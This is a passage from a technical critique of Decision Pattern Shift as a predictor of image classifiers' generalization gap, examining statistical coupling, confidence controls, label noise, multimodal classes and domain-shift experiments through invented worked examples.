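| 1 | 5.1 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
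| 0 (hidden) | 4.1 | 1.24 | 0.40 |

The loss and the shift now rise together, with a Pearson's r above 0.99 over the four rows. Plotted against the ear contribution, both stay low at first and then climb. Because the two curves have similar shapes, plotting one quantity against the other gives nearly a straight line. This seems to me the best reason to expect a linear relation, and it is distinct from the dominance of the first-order term.

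The shift does not rise with the loss when all the usual features are equally faint, as in image C. Halving every contribution of the typical dog raises the loss to 0.80 but leaves the shift at zero. How well DPS tracks the loss therefore depends on whether difficult photographs mostly lack some of the usual features or mostly show all of them weakly.

In *Angular Visual Hardness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied a related angle, the one between an image's features and the weights of its correct class. The logit for that class is the product of the features' length, the weights' length and the cosine of this angle. During training on ImageNet, the average angle stopped improving early, while the features kept getting longer. They conjecture that the network lowers the loss on easy images by lengthening their features. On a hard image whose angle still favours the wrong class, longer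 features would make the loss worse, so they grow less. Hard images would then have both a wide angle and short features, and a measure of angle would also reflect length.

Their own measurements support this only for some networks. In AlexNet and VGG-19, feature length differed clearly between images that people found easy to recognize and images they found hard, but in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 it hardly differed. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) provides some further support for using an angle. It corrects overconfident networks by adjusting feature length and leaves the angle unchanged, on the grounds that the angle already matches accuracy. However, both works use the angle to the class weights, whereas DPS uses the angle to an average training pattern.

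### What the two measures share

The way Deng and colleagues define DPS and the gap probably makes them somewhat correlated. Both depend on the same contributions, which form the pattern and add up to the correct class's logit.

The shift and the loss also both depend on the image's label, so a labeling mistake can raise both. Suppose someone labels a test photograph of a cat "dog" by mistake. The network does the same calculations whatever the label is, but the loss jumps because the "dog" probability is low. The shift probably jumps too, because a cat's contributions to the "dog" logit are unlikely to have the proportions typical of dogs.

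The name "per-sample gap" can also mislead. Within a class, the gap is the test loss minus a constant, so it has the same correlation with DPS as the test loss does. This is almost true across the whole test set if every class has a training loss near zero. A graph of single images therefore mostly shows whether images with unusual patterns have high losses, and training affects the comparison mainly through the average pattern. This objection applies less to the class-level gap when training losses differ between classes, because subtracting them can change the order of the classes.

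*How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* explains mathematical coupling, in which two correlated variables share a source of variation. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* gives the standard illustration, in which X and Y are unrelated random variables, but X still has a correlation of about −0.71 with Y − X because X appears in both. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* recounts Karl Pearson's 1897 demonstration that dividing two unrelated quantities by the same third quantity produces a correlation of about 0.5 if all three have the same relative spread.

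The coupling between DPS and the loss is looser. Images A, B and C show that neither determines the other, so there is no fixed figure like −0.71 to subtract, but a simulation could estimate how much correlation is built in. For each class, we could create artificial patterns by drawing each channel's contribution independently from its values in real images, then compute the shift and the loss with the rival logits held fixed. Any correlation among these patterns would come from the arithmetic and the spread of each channel, not from an organized change in how the network combines its features.

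The shift and the loss both depend on the channel contributions that produce the logit. This overlap weakens the claim that their correlation shows something about generalization beyond the fact that some test images get low scores for their correct class. The correlation is still useful, because finding the channels behind a high loss requires a breakdown tied to that loss.

### Controls for the logit and for confidence

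The simplest control is to correlate the correct class's logit with the gap over the same images. If the logit alone correlates with the gap as strongly as DPS does, the correlation is no reason to prefer the full pattern. The probability of the correct class can't serve as a control because the loss is minus its logarithm, so nothing would remain for the shift to explain. The network's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any class, is a fairer control because it doesn't use the label.

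A partial correlation goes one step further and removes the part of the relation that both variables share with a third. With x for the shift, y for the gap and z for the logit,

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √( (1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²) )

Suppose the shift and the gap have a correlation of 0.8. If each has a correlation of −0.5 with the logit, their partial correlation controlling for the logit is 0.73, and the pattern carries a good deal of information beyond the logit. If each instead has a correlation of −0.9 with the logit, the partial correlation is −0.05, and the pattern adds practically no information.

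*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) applies this control to vision models, removing the effect of mean accuracy from two measures that both changed as the images got worse. Ranks would be safer here because the loss is a curved function of the logit. *Popular but Wrong* (2025), a study of language models, converts all variables to ranks, removes the part that the control predicts, and correlates the remainders. It also compares correct and wrong answers within four bands of similar confidence. For DPS, the equivalent would be to check whether, among dog photographs with a "dog" logit of about 7, those with larger shifts have higher losses. In the example, A and B have equal losses because the rival logit is fixed. In a real network, the grass that replaces the ears in B might also raise the "cow" logit, so the shift would carry information that the "dog" logit lacks.

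Deng and colleagues report none of these controls. Their only baseline is the shift in activation patterns, which has a similar overall correlation with the gap. That comparison tests whether weighting the channels by their effect on the class helps, but not whether either kind of pattern adds information about the gap beyond the logit or confidence.

Softmax confidence is a hard baseline to beat. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared many scores for detecting a classifier's errors, on ordinary test images and under several kinds of distribution shift, and found that plain softmax confidence was the best overall. *Angular Gap* (2022) measures difficulty by the angles between features and class weights, and acknowledges that this angular similarity can be seen as a nonlinear version of confidence.

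Studies of other internal measures show how much such a control can change the result. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) scored images by how far their features lie from those of training images. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Comparing an image only with training images of its predicted class, instead of with all training images, improved AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with confidence, that advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding a feature distance to confidence made error detection worse in the single run reported.

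DPS also compares each image with a class average, so it could overlap heavily with confidence in the same way. But Shin and Kim also explain why an internal measure can add information. Confidence is a single number, and small changes to the features affect it along only one direction in the 768-dimensional feature space of the network they analyze. The swap of ears for grass between A and B leaves confidence unchanged. In their experiments, the useful extra signal came from what remained of the features after they removed the 512 main directions of variation. Decision patterns give little weight to channels that barely affect the class, so they may suppress some of this signal.

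Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran the kind of test that DPS needs on a different measure, perturbation consistency. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation or some blur, and recorded how the output changed. They proved that a change can alter the predicted class only if the margin, the difference between the two highest logits, is at most √2 times the size of the logit change. An unstable prediction may therefore just have a small margin. When they compared images with similar margins, the size of the logit change detected errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance. But consistency did better than the margin on images corrupted with noise, so a measure that is redundant on clean images can still be useful where confidence is misleading.

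Another approach is to choose an outcome that the network's own output doesn't determine. Chen, Liu and colleagues used the share of human annotators who assigned an ImageNet picture to its labelled class. In ResNet-50, their angle measure had a rank correlation of 0.36 with this share, against 0.325 for the probability of the correct class. The gap was smaller in VGG-19, at 0.349 against 0.335. An angle can therefore be slightly more informative about difficulty than the network's probability. For DPS, a comparable outcome would be the loss on the same image in a second, separately trained network, because that loss depends on the same label as the shift but not on the contributions used to calculate the shift.

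## How strong is the correlation for images, classes and datasets, and what weakens it?

Deng and colleagues did not run these controls, but they measured how closely DPS follows the generalization gap when the test images come from the same source as the training images. They used CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and, to save computing time, 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On each dataset they trained networks from three families: a ResNet with 32 or 34 layers, VGG16, and a GoogLeNet. They label the GoogLeNet "InceptionV4", which is the name of a later and much deeper network in the same family.

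### Single images

When each point on the graph is a single test image, Pearson's r is at least 0.78 for every combination of dataset and network. It is 0.930 for VGG16 on CIFAR-100. Correlations are somewhat lower on ImageNet than on the other two datasets.

A straight line through the points explains 86% of the variance in the gap when r is 0.930 and 61% when r is 0.78. The typical error matters more for predicting the gap of a single image. Predicting from the line gives an error √(1 − r²) times as large as guessing the average gap for every image. This factor is 0.37 when r is 0.930 and 0.63 when r is 0.78, so in the weakest case the shift removes a little over a third of the error.

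Deng and colleagues also report p < 0.001 for these correlations, but this adds almost nothing because there are so many images. With CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, even an r of 0.033 would reach p < 0.001.

The correlation r over all test images can be high even if the gap does not grow steadily with the shift. Deng and colleagues observe that correctly classified test images sit close to the training images of their class, while misclassified ones have larger shifts and lie near or beyond the edge of the class. Misclassified images also have high losses, almost by definition. The next table describes an invented test set with these two groups. Standard deviations, which measure the spread around each average, are in brackets.

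| Prediction | Share of images | Average shift | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.1 (0.2) |
| Wrong | 30% | 0.50 (0.15) | 3.0 (1.0) |

If the shift and the gap were unrelated within the correct predictions and within the wrong ones, so that a wrong prediction with a shift of 0.7 had the same expected gap as one with a shift of 0.3, r over all the images would still be 0.84. A measure that only separated right answers from wrong ones could therefore produce correlations in the reported range. Such a measure would be useful for finding errors, but its correlation would not support the claim that a larger shift goes with a proportionally larger gap. Deng and colleagues do not report separate correlations for the correct and the wrong predictions, which would show whether the two are related within each group.

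### Classes

The class-level graphs have one point per class, with 100 points for CIFAR-100, 200 for TinyImageNet and 50 for the ImageNet subset. Deng and colleagues also find a strong linear trend here, and describe the correlation coefficients across all levels as typically above 0.8.

Averaging can greatly raise or lower a correlation. An image's shift and gap both depend partly on its class and partly on the individual picture. Suppose that differences between classes account for 10% of the variance in each quantity, and that each class has 100 test images, as in CIFAR-100. Averaging over each class leaves the variance from class differences at 0.1 but divides the variance from individual pictures by 100, from 0.9 to 0.009.

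| Where shift and gap are related | r over images | r over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Only between classes | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Only between images of the same class | 0.90 | 0.08 |

In the top row, the class parts of the shift and the gap match perfectly, but the individual parts are unrelated. The shift therefore ranks the classes very well but is nearly useless for judging a single image. In the bottom row, the individual parts match perfectly and the class parts are unrelated, so the shift works for single images but fails for classes. Since neither correlation implies the other, strong correlations for both images and classes are better evidence than either alone.

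The class-level correlation could also arise because some classes contain much more varied pictures than others. In a varied class, even the training images have patterns scattered widely around their average, so the test images will have a high DPS even without a shift from training to testing. Varied classes are also harder to learn from a limited number of examples, so they probably have larger gaps. We could test this explanation by subtracting the average DPS of a class's training images from its class-level DPS. This would be easy because computing the class-mean pattern already requires every training image's pattern. If the correlation remained, varied classes could not be the whole explanation.

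### Datasets

The dataset-level graph has nine points, one for each pairing of the three datasets and three networks in the main experiments. Deng and colleagues again report a strong linear trend, but nine points are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

The usual way to calculate the uncertainty of r is to convert it into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). The 95% interval for z is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points, and reversing the conversion gives the interval for r. For r = 0.9 and nine points, z is 1.47 and its interval runs from 0.67 to 2.27.

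| Number of points | Example | 95% interval for an r of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Pairs of dataset and network | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| 50 | Classes in the ImageNet subset | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 200 | Classes in TinyImageNet | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| 10,000 | Test images in CIFAR-100 | 0.896 to 0.904 |

If the nine pairs gave an r of 0.9, the line through them might explain anywhere from about a third to nearly all of the variance in the gap.

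Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes independent points. The nine pairs share three datasets, and three networks trained on TinyImageNet will probably have more similar gaps than three networks trained on different datasets. The nine points may therefore carry little more information than three independent points would, and the formula gives no interval for n = 3.

Shared datasets can also reverse the meaning of the correlation. Each cell in the invented results below gives a network's average shift, followed by its gap.

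| Dataset | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.08, 0.6 | 0.10, 0.5 | 0.12, 0.4 |
| Medium | 0.18, 1.1 | 0.20, 1.0 | 0.22, 0.9 |
| Hard | 0.28, 1.6 | 0.30, 1.5 | 0.32, 1.4 |

Over all nine pairs, r is 0.92. Within each dataset, however, r is −1, so the network with the largest shift has the smallest gap. The overall correlation is high only because both quantities are larger on harder datasets.

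To rule this out, we would have to hold the dataset fixed and vary the training, for instance the learning rate or the amount of regularization (which discourages a network from fitting its training images too closely). Jiang and colleagues did this for more than 40 other measures. Deng and colleagues plot one point per pair, so their results do not show whether DPS can identify the best of several networks trained on the same data, which is the usual purpose of a measure of generalization.

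*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) used a broader design to test a related measure. It compared circuits, the parts of a network that carry most of the calculation for a class. The score is high when a class's circuit stays similar across domains and differs from the circuits of other classes. Across 48 models on PACS, combining four architectures, four training methods and three regularization settings, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unseen domain. Among networks with the same architecture, the correlation was between 0.91 and 0.95, so differences between architectures do not explain the result. These figures concern new domains and a different measure, but the same grid of models would suit DPS well.

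*Inside-Out* (2026) uses a similar design for transformers, a newer type of network. Its models for PACS start from five pretrained networks and one with random weights, and vary in learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Because many networks are trained on the same images, each test domain can have its own graph, in which only the networks differ.

### Activation patterns as a baseline

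Deng and colleagues repeated the test on single images with activation patterns, whose shift has a similar overall correlation with the gap.

They still prefer decision patterns because the two measures disagree about many individual images. For VGG16 on TinyImageNet, nearly 40% of the correctly classified test images have a large activation shift but a small decision pattern shift. They interpret this as benign drift, a change in the features that makes little difference to the class score. The earlier spaniel that moves from a path to a lawn is an example. Treating a large activation shift as a sign of trouble would raise a false alarm for all of these images.

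How many images fall into this group depends on what counts as "large" and "small", and the two measures have different scales. For VGG16 on TinyImageNet, the average similarity between images of the same class is 0.586 for activation patterns and 0.845 for decision patterns. If these figures describe training images, the typical training image has an activation shift of about 0.23 and a DPS of about 0.08. A cut-off of 0.2 for both measures would then classify its activation shift as large and its DPS as small. It would be fairer to count a shift as large when it exceeds that of, say, 95% of the training images on the same measure.

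VGG16 on TinyImageNet is also an unusually favourable case for decision patterns. Deng and colleagues report within-class similarity for twelve combinations of network and dataset, and this one has the largest difference between the two kinds of pattern, 0.259. The difference is only 0.023 for VGG16 on CIFAR-100, so the weighting has much less activation drift to remove. The share of correct predictions with benign drift is probably well below 40% in that case.

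The 40% figure covers only correct predictions. A measure that gave every image a small shift would raise no false alarms, but it would also miss every error. To judge whether DPS is the better warning sign, we also need the share of wrong predictions with a small DPS. The overall correlations are similar, so if DPS avoids many false alarms among the correct predictions, it may do worse elsewhere, perhaps among the errors.

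The comparison does support the narrower claim that many images with unusual features still get their class score from the usual channels, and that DPS can separate these images from those whose score comes from unusual channels. Decision patterns are therefore more useful for finding which channels caused a bad prediction. If the goal is only to predict the size of the gap, these results give no clear reason to compute gradients and weights instead of comparing activations.

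### Label noise and classes with several typical patterns

Unreliable training labels can distort the class-mean patterns that DPS uses as its reference. To measure the effect, Deng and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch on CIFAR-100 three times, randomly changing 0%, 20% and 40% of the training labels. The correlation over test images fell from 0.930 without noise to 0.855 with 20% noise, and further with 40%.

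When the correlation drops from 0.930 to 0.855, the share of the variance that the line leaves unexplained nearly doubles, from 14% to 27%. But 0.855 is still higher than the weakest result with clean labels, so the choice of dataset and network can matter more than mislabeling a fifth of the images.

Deng and colleagues' explanation is that wrong labels make the patterns within a class inconsistent or split them into several clusters, called modes. Suppose a network has only two channels and the class "boat" has two equally common modes. Half of its training images get their whole score from the sail channel, and the other half from the hull channel. Their patterns at unit length are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and its cosine similarity with either pattern is 0.5/√0.5, or 0.71. Every training image therefore has a DPS of 0.29, and so does every test image that closely resembles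 one, even though the data has not shifted.

If the network relied equally on the sail and the hull for a test image, that image would have a DPS of zero. It would look like the most typical boat, even though it is the only one for which the network combines evidence in a way not found in any training image.

The problem grows with the number of modes. If a class has m equally common modes at right angles to each other, every training image has a DPS of 1 − 1/√m, which is 0.42 for three modes and 0.50 for four. When the modes are unequally common, the error falls mainly on images of the rarer mode. If 80% of the boats rely on the sail and 20% on the hull, the average pattern is (0.8, 0.2). The sail boats have a DPS of 0.03, but the hull boats have a DPS of 0.76, even though the network has seen plenty of them in training.

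This can happen even when the labels are correct, because a class can contain several visual types. The within-class similarities suggest that this is uncommon in the networks that Deng and colleagues tested. In a large class with two equal modes at right angles, the average similarity between images would be 0.5, while most of the reported averages are above 0.9. But those are averages over classes, so if 5 of 100 classes had a similarity of 0.5 and the rest had 0.95, the overall average would still be 0.93. The five classes would stand out in a class-level graph because they would have an average shift of 0.29 and possibly no generalization gap.

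One remedy would be to cluster each class's training patterns and compare a test image with the nearest cluster average. In the boat example, the shift of every training image would fall to zero, and only the image that combined sail and hull would be unusual, with a DPS of 0.29.

However, I doubt that multiple modes explain much of the drop under random label noise. In CIFAR-100 with 20% noise spread evenly over the classes, about 80% of the training images labelled "wolf" show wolves, and the other 20% come from the 99 other classes. Suppose that the mislabelled images from each class have "wolf" patterns at right angles to those of the wolves and of every other class. Each class then pulls the average very weakly in its own direction. The cosine similarity between this average, which serves as the reference, and the pattern of a real wolf stays above 0.999, and even with 40% noise it is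 0.998.

If real networks behave roughly like this, the lower correlation must have another cause, possibly memorization. To give a wolf the wrong label "bus", the network has to learn something peculiar to that one photograph. A test wolf that shares the peculiarity could then get a high "bus" score while its contributions to "wolf" stay almost normal, which would raise the loss without raising DPS. Because Deng and colleagues changed the labels themselves, they could test this by recalculating the class averages from the correctly labelled images alone. The correlation would return to about 0.93 if the mislabelled images had distorted the averages, but stay at 0.855 if the cause lies in what the network learned.

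Labelling mistakes in real collections are often systematic, which distorts the reference more than random mistakes do. If 40% of the images labelled "wolf" were foxes, with patterns at right angles to those of wolves, a real wolf would have a DPS of 0.17 instead of almost zero. Mislabelled test images, like the earlier cat labelled "dog", probably strengthen the correlation.

### Classes that share features

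Deng and colleagues attribute the lower correlation on ImageNet to greater confusion between classes. A plausible mechanism is that when two classes rely on many of the same channels, a small change in the remaining channels can switch the prediction from one to the other.

Suppose a network has a fur channel, a muzzle channel and a whisker channel. Its weights are 2, 1 and 0 for "dog" and 2, 0 and 1 for "cat". A typical dog has activations of 4, 3 and 0, and a test photograph of another dog has activations of 4, 2 and 3.

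| Photograph | Contributions to "dog" | "Dog" logit | "Cat" logit | Loss | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 8, 3, 0 | 11 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.000 |
| Test dog | 8, 2, 0 | 10 | 11 | 1.31 | 0.006 |

The network classifies the test dog as a cat, but its shift is tiny. Fur adds 8 to both logits, so it doesn't affect their difference or the loss. But that 8 makes up most of the "dog" pattern, so it largely determines the angle. DPS therefore gives most weight to evidence that can't distinguish the two classes.

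Classes do share channels to this extent in some networks. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes each CIFAR-10 class with a vector of how selectively each channel in the third convolutional layer of a small network responds to it. The cosine similarity is 0.97 between "cat" and "dog", 0.92 between "automobile" and "truck", and 0.72 on average between animals and vehicles. These vectors do not weight the channels by their effect on the class score, so they are closer to activation patterns than to decision patterns.

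Deng and colleagues' figures for similarity between classes do not fit their explanation well. In ResNet and VGG16, a class's decision pattern is less similar to its nearest neighbour's on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, so by this measure ImageNet classes are the easiest to tell apart. ImageNet is the most confusable of the three datasets only in GoogLeNet, where it is almost level with TinyImageNet.

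Activation patterns fit the explanation better. They are more similar between classes on ImageNet than on TinyImageNet in all three networks, but less similar on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 in ResNet and VGG16. Neither kind of pattern measures confusion directly, so a better test would be to count how often the network confuses each pair of classes, then check whether r is lower among the classes it confuses most often.

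Chance is unlikely to explain the lower correlation on ImageNet. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so 50 classes supply 2,500. With that many points, an r of 0.78 has a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.79, far below the 0.930 for VGG16 on CIFAR-100. ImageNet photographs are larger and more varied than those in CIFAR-100, and VGG16's patterns within a class are much less consistent on ImageNet, with a similarity of 0.835 against 0.993. The average pattern of an inconsistent class is less representative, which would weaken the correlation even if the network never confused two classes. But ResNet's within-class similarity is higher on ImageNet (0.960) than on CIFAR-100 (0.925), so inconsistency within classes can't be a general explanation either.

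### Untested architectures

All three network families are convolutional, and their original versions date from 2014 and 2015. Deng and colleagues name vision transformers as the next step. No replication, published critique or transformer version of DPS seems to have appeared between May and early October 2026, so the correlations rest on the original experiments.

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector. In every layer, it updates each vector with information from the others. Many versions add an extra vector, the class token, and calculate the logits from its final state with a linear head. If we multiplied each entry of that final state by its weight for a class, the products would add up to the class's logit, apart from the bias, so we could calculate a decision pattern without approximation.

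However, the shifts would not be directly comparable with those of convolutional networks. In a convolutional network, a ReLU usually keeps activations from being negative. With a linear head, a channel's contribution to a given class then never changes sign, and DPS can't exceed 1. The entries of a class token can be positive or negative, so the same entry could support "dog" in one image and count against it in another. DPS could then reach 2, and the average over the training images might be less representative of any one of them.

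Some evidence suggests that transformers have stable internal structure for each class. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeatedly extracts circuits for the classes of Imagenette, a small set of ImageNet classes, using a different random seed each time. Of all the connections found, 34.5% appear in at least 90% of the runs for the same class. The circuits also become more stable when more images are used to find them, so a reference pattern for a transformer may need a fairly large sample. But each circuit summarizes many images, so its stability does not show that the model uses the same connections for two individual dog photographs, which DPS would require.

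One version of the Circuit Shift Score in *Inside-Out* is similar in form to DPS. It is one minus the cosine similarity between two vectors, each listing the strengths of all the connections in a transformer's circuit for one set of images. The two sets could be, for example, the original test set and photographs from another hospital. Because the score compares whole sets, it is not defined for a single image and cannot be related to that image's loss.

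For single images, the closest evidence comes from *LogitDynamics* (Beigelman and Freiman, 2026), which tests ways to detect errors made by ViT-Large, a vision transformer. One baseline, a Mahalanobis score, measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. The paper evaluates each method by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for perfect detection and equals the error rate for random guessing. On CIFAR-100, where the network misclassified 6.9% of the images, the area was 0.106 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.420 for the margin between the two highest logits. On ImageNet, where it misclassified 20.3%, the values were 0.324 and 0.547.

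So distance from a class average was a weak sign of error in this transformer, much weaker than the output. DPS might do better because it weights each feature by its effect on the class and compares the image with its correct class rather than the nearest one. Much of any improvement could come from using the correct class, since a misclassified image may lie very close to the average of the wrong class.

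## What happens when the test images come from another domain?

The correlations between DPS and the gap were all measured on test images from the same source as the training images. For images from other sources, Deng and colleagues report distributions instead. They compute the DPS of every test image, plot how often each value occurs, and call the curve the DPS spectrum. They compare five scenarios, all with VGG16.

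| Scenario | Test images | Loss of accuracy | DPS spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal generalization | CIFAR-10 classes with a small gap | Under 3% | Concentrated near zero |
| In-distribution degradation | CIFAR-10 classes with a large gap | Over 10% | Further right |
| Domain shift | CIFAR-10-C with snow, Gaussian blur or low contrast | About 25%, 50% and 70% | Further right with each step, with a shrinking peak near zero |
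| New source | STL-10, resized to 32 by 32 pixels | Under 20% | Close to in-distribution degradation |
| Shortcut learning | Colored MNIST with random colours | Not given | A peak near zero and several others |

Deng and colleagues give no averages, widths or correlations for these curves, so their evidence is the order of the distributions for one architecture. The step from the first scenario to the second also adds little, because the researchers chose these classes by their accuracy gaps, and the class-level graphs had already linked larger gaps with larger shifts.

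### Snow, blur and low contrast

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 main kinds of artificial damage, each at five severities. Deng and colleagues used three kinds at the highest severity, chosen to range from mild to severe. The more accuracy fell, the further right the spectrum moved.

Low contrast had the largest DPS of the three. DPS stays at zero when all the usual features fade in proportion, so low contrast can't simply have had that effect, even though we might expect it to.

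Thresholds inside the network are a likely reason. Suppose the ear and muzzle channels each subtract 1 from their input and replace negative results with zero, and both have a weight of 1 for "dog". Inputs of 5 and 3 give contributions of 4 and 2. At a third of the contrast, the inputs are 1.67 and 1, so the contributions are 0.67 and 0. The muzzle no longer contributes to the pattern, and DPS is 0.11.

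However, more errors alone could cause the rightward movement. In the invented test set from earlier, correct predictions have an average shift of 0.05 and wrong ones an average of 0.50, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.15. Suppose these figures stay the same whatever the damage to the images, and the network classifies 93% of clean images correctly. In the next table, the reported accuracy losses are treated as percentage points.

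| Test images | Share wrong | Average shift | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Snow | 32% | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian blur | 57% | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Low contrast | 77% | 0.40 | 0.23 |

As severity increases, the average shift rises and the peak near zero shrinks, even though wrong predictions on low-contrast images have no larger shifts than wrong predictions on clean ones. A measure that only separated right predictions from wrong ones would produce the same order.

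The width of the spectra could settle this. Deng and colleagues describe the spectra as "shifting rightward and contracting" as generalization gets worse. In the invented example, the spread nearly doubles from clean images to snow and is still wide at low contrast. If the real spectra narrowed as they moved right, most images must have shifted together, probably including some that the network still classified correctly. That would be evidence of a general change in how the network uses its features. But "contracting" could refer only to the shrinking peak near zero.

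CIFAR-10-C would allow a much stronger test, because every damaged image has a clean original. We could subtract the DPS of the clean image from that of the damaged one, do the same for the loss, and correlate the two differences. This would remove the effect of anything that made a photograph unusual or difficult before it was damaged. The 15 kinds of damage at five severities would also give 75 points for a dataset-level graph, all with the same network, classes and photographs.

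Deng and colleagues name no shifted test set among the points on the published dataset-level graph, so readers can't use it to tell how much DPS should rise when the network loses 25% of its accuracy because of snow.

### STL-10

STL-10 is a separate collection of photographs with nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues shrank its 96-by-96-pixel images to fit the network. Accuracy fell by less than 20%, but the spectrum stayed close to that of the harder CIFAR-10 classes and did not shift noticeably to the right. They conclude that images from a new source do not necessarily change a network's decision patterns or make it fail.

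This is reasonable if accuracy fell only a little. But a fall of 19% would not be far from the 25% fall for snow, which did shift the spectrum. In that case, DPS would have failed to reflect much of a substantial gap.

The choice between these readings depends on the exact loss of accuracy, which Deng and colleagues do not give. With the same invented figures, CIFAR-10 classes with a gap of 12 points and almost perfect training accuracy would have 12% of their test images wrong and an average shift of 0.10. If accuracy fell from 93% to 88% on STL-10, the error rate and average shift would be the same as for those classes. The two spectra should then look alike, and STL-10 would not be an exception. If accuracy fell to 74%, the average shift would be 0.17, much closer to the 0.19 for snow than to the 0.10 for the hard classes.

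The true figure is probably in the upper part of the range, because a 20% bound would be an odd way to describe a 5% fall. A missed gap is therefore a serious possibility.

DPS would miss the gap if the new errors came mainly from higher logits for rival classes. For example, a shrunken STL-10 photograph of a dog might show the usual ears and muzzle but also contain fine detail that raises the "cat" logit.

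Comparing the misclassified images would distinguish between the two explanations. If wrong predictions on STL-10 have much smaller shifts than wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, DPS does not capture the cause of the new errors. If the shifts are just as large, the additional errors are too few to change the curve visibly.

The classes introduce another uncertainty. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine classes, but the tenth is frogs in CIFAR-10 and monkeys in STL-10. Deng and colleagues do not explain how they handled the monkey images, although this affects both the accuracy and the shift.

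Suppose the test set included the monkey images, and the network correctly classified 93% of the images in the nine shared classes. Every monkey image would count as an error because the network has no "monkey" logit, so overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 93%, or about 84%. Accuracy would fall by about 9 points even if the network did as well on the shared classes as it had on images from the original source. That is almost half of the largest fall that Deng and colleagues allow for.

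Monkey images also have no decision pattern for their correct class. Reusing the vacant "frog" label for them would mean comparing their contributions to "frog" with those of real frogs, which would probably produce a large shift for a tenth of the test set. No such shift is visible, which suggests that Deng and colleagues left the monkeys out, but they should have said so.

### Colour as a shortcut

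A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue that correlates with the correct label in the training images but does not help define the class. In Colored MNIST, the cue is the colour of the handwritten digits. Deng and colleagues trained VGG16 on digits whose colour was strongly correlated with their label, then tested it on digits without that correlation.

The spectrum had a peak near zero and several separate peaks further right. They attribute this to the network learning a distinct decision pattern for each colour. When the colours are random, each one activates different channels and moves the pattern by a different amount.

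An invented network that classifies three digits shows how this can happen. In training, every 0 is red, every 1 is green and every 2 is blue. The network has one channel for each colour and one for the round shape of a 0. The table gives the channels' contributions to the "0" logit when the test image shows a 0. The loss counts only the strongest rival class.

| Colour of the 0 | Contributions (red, green, blue, shape) | "0" logit | Strongest rival logit | Loss | DPS |
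|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4, 0, 0, 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Green | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.13 | 0.55 |
| Blue | 0, 0, −3, 2 | −1 | 4 | 5.01 | 0.75 |

The green 0 loses the contribution from red, which leaves only the shape. The blue 0 loses it too, and blue also counts against "0". If a third of the test images have each colour, the spectrum has three peaks, at 0, 0.55 and 0.75. The peak at 0 consists of digits that have their training colour. With ten digits and ten equally common colours, that peak would contain one image in ten.

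The real peaks might have another cause, such as differences between the digits. If the explanation is right, each peak should contain only certain combinations of colour and digit. Labelling each image in the plot with both would test this. Ten digits and ten colours give 90 wrong combinations, so many of them would have to produce similar shifts for the spectrum to have only a few peaks.

The positions of the peaks may also change from one training run to the next. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) warns that attribution heat maps can vary with the random seed used in training, so it repeats its shortcut analysis with several seeds. Its main correlations stayed stable for both ResNet50 and InceptionV3. Deng and colleagues show a single curve for Colored MNIST.

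They call shortcut learning an extreme form of domain shift and place it at the end of a continuous degradation. The other spectra partly support ranking the failures by severity, but the Colored MNIST network was trained on different images for a different task. Its several peaks are better understood as a sign of a different kind of failure, in which some test images keep their normal pattern and others lose the main cue entirely.

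### A shortcut that still works

If the test digits keep their training colours, every 0 is red, as in the first row of the table. The shift and loss in that row are both zero to two decimal places. The network has hardly learned what a 0 looks like, yet both DPS and the generalization gap are low.

DPS correctly shows no gap here. In this network, colour contributes two thirds of the training average's "0" score, so reliance on colour can count as a departure from that average only when a test image lacks the usual colour.

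*Feature salience* (2026) argues that shortcut learning is not a problem in itself, since an association can hold across domains if stable natural causes produce both the cue and the label. A network that recognizes camels partly by desert sand may do well on many collections of photographs because camels live in deserts, but it will do worse on photographs taken in zoos.

A low DPS is therefore not evidence that a network uses the features its designers intended. To find a working shortcut, we could work out what the strongest channels in the class-mean pattern respond to. Or we could deliberately break the association between the shortcut and the class, as Deng and colleagues did with colour, and see whether the shift and the loss rise.

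### Natural changes of domain

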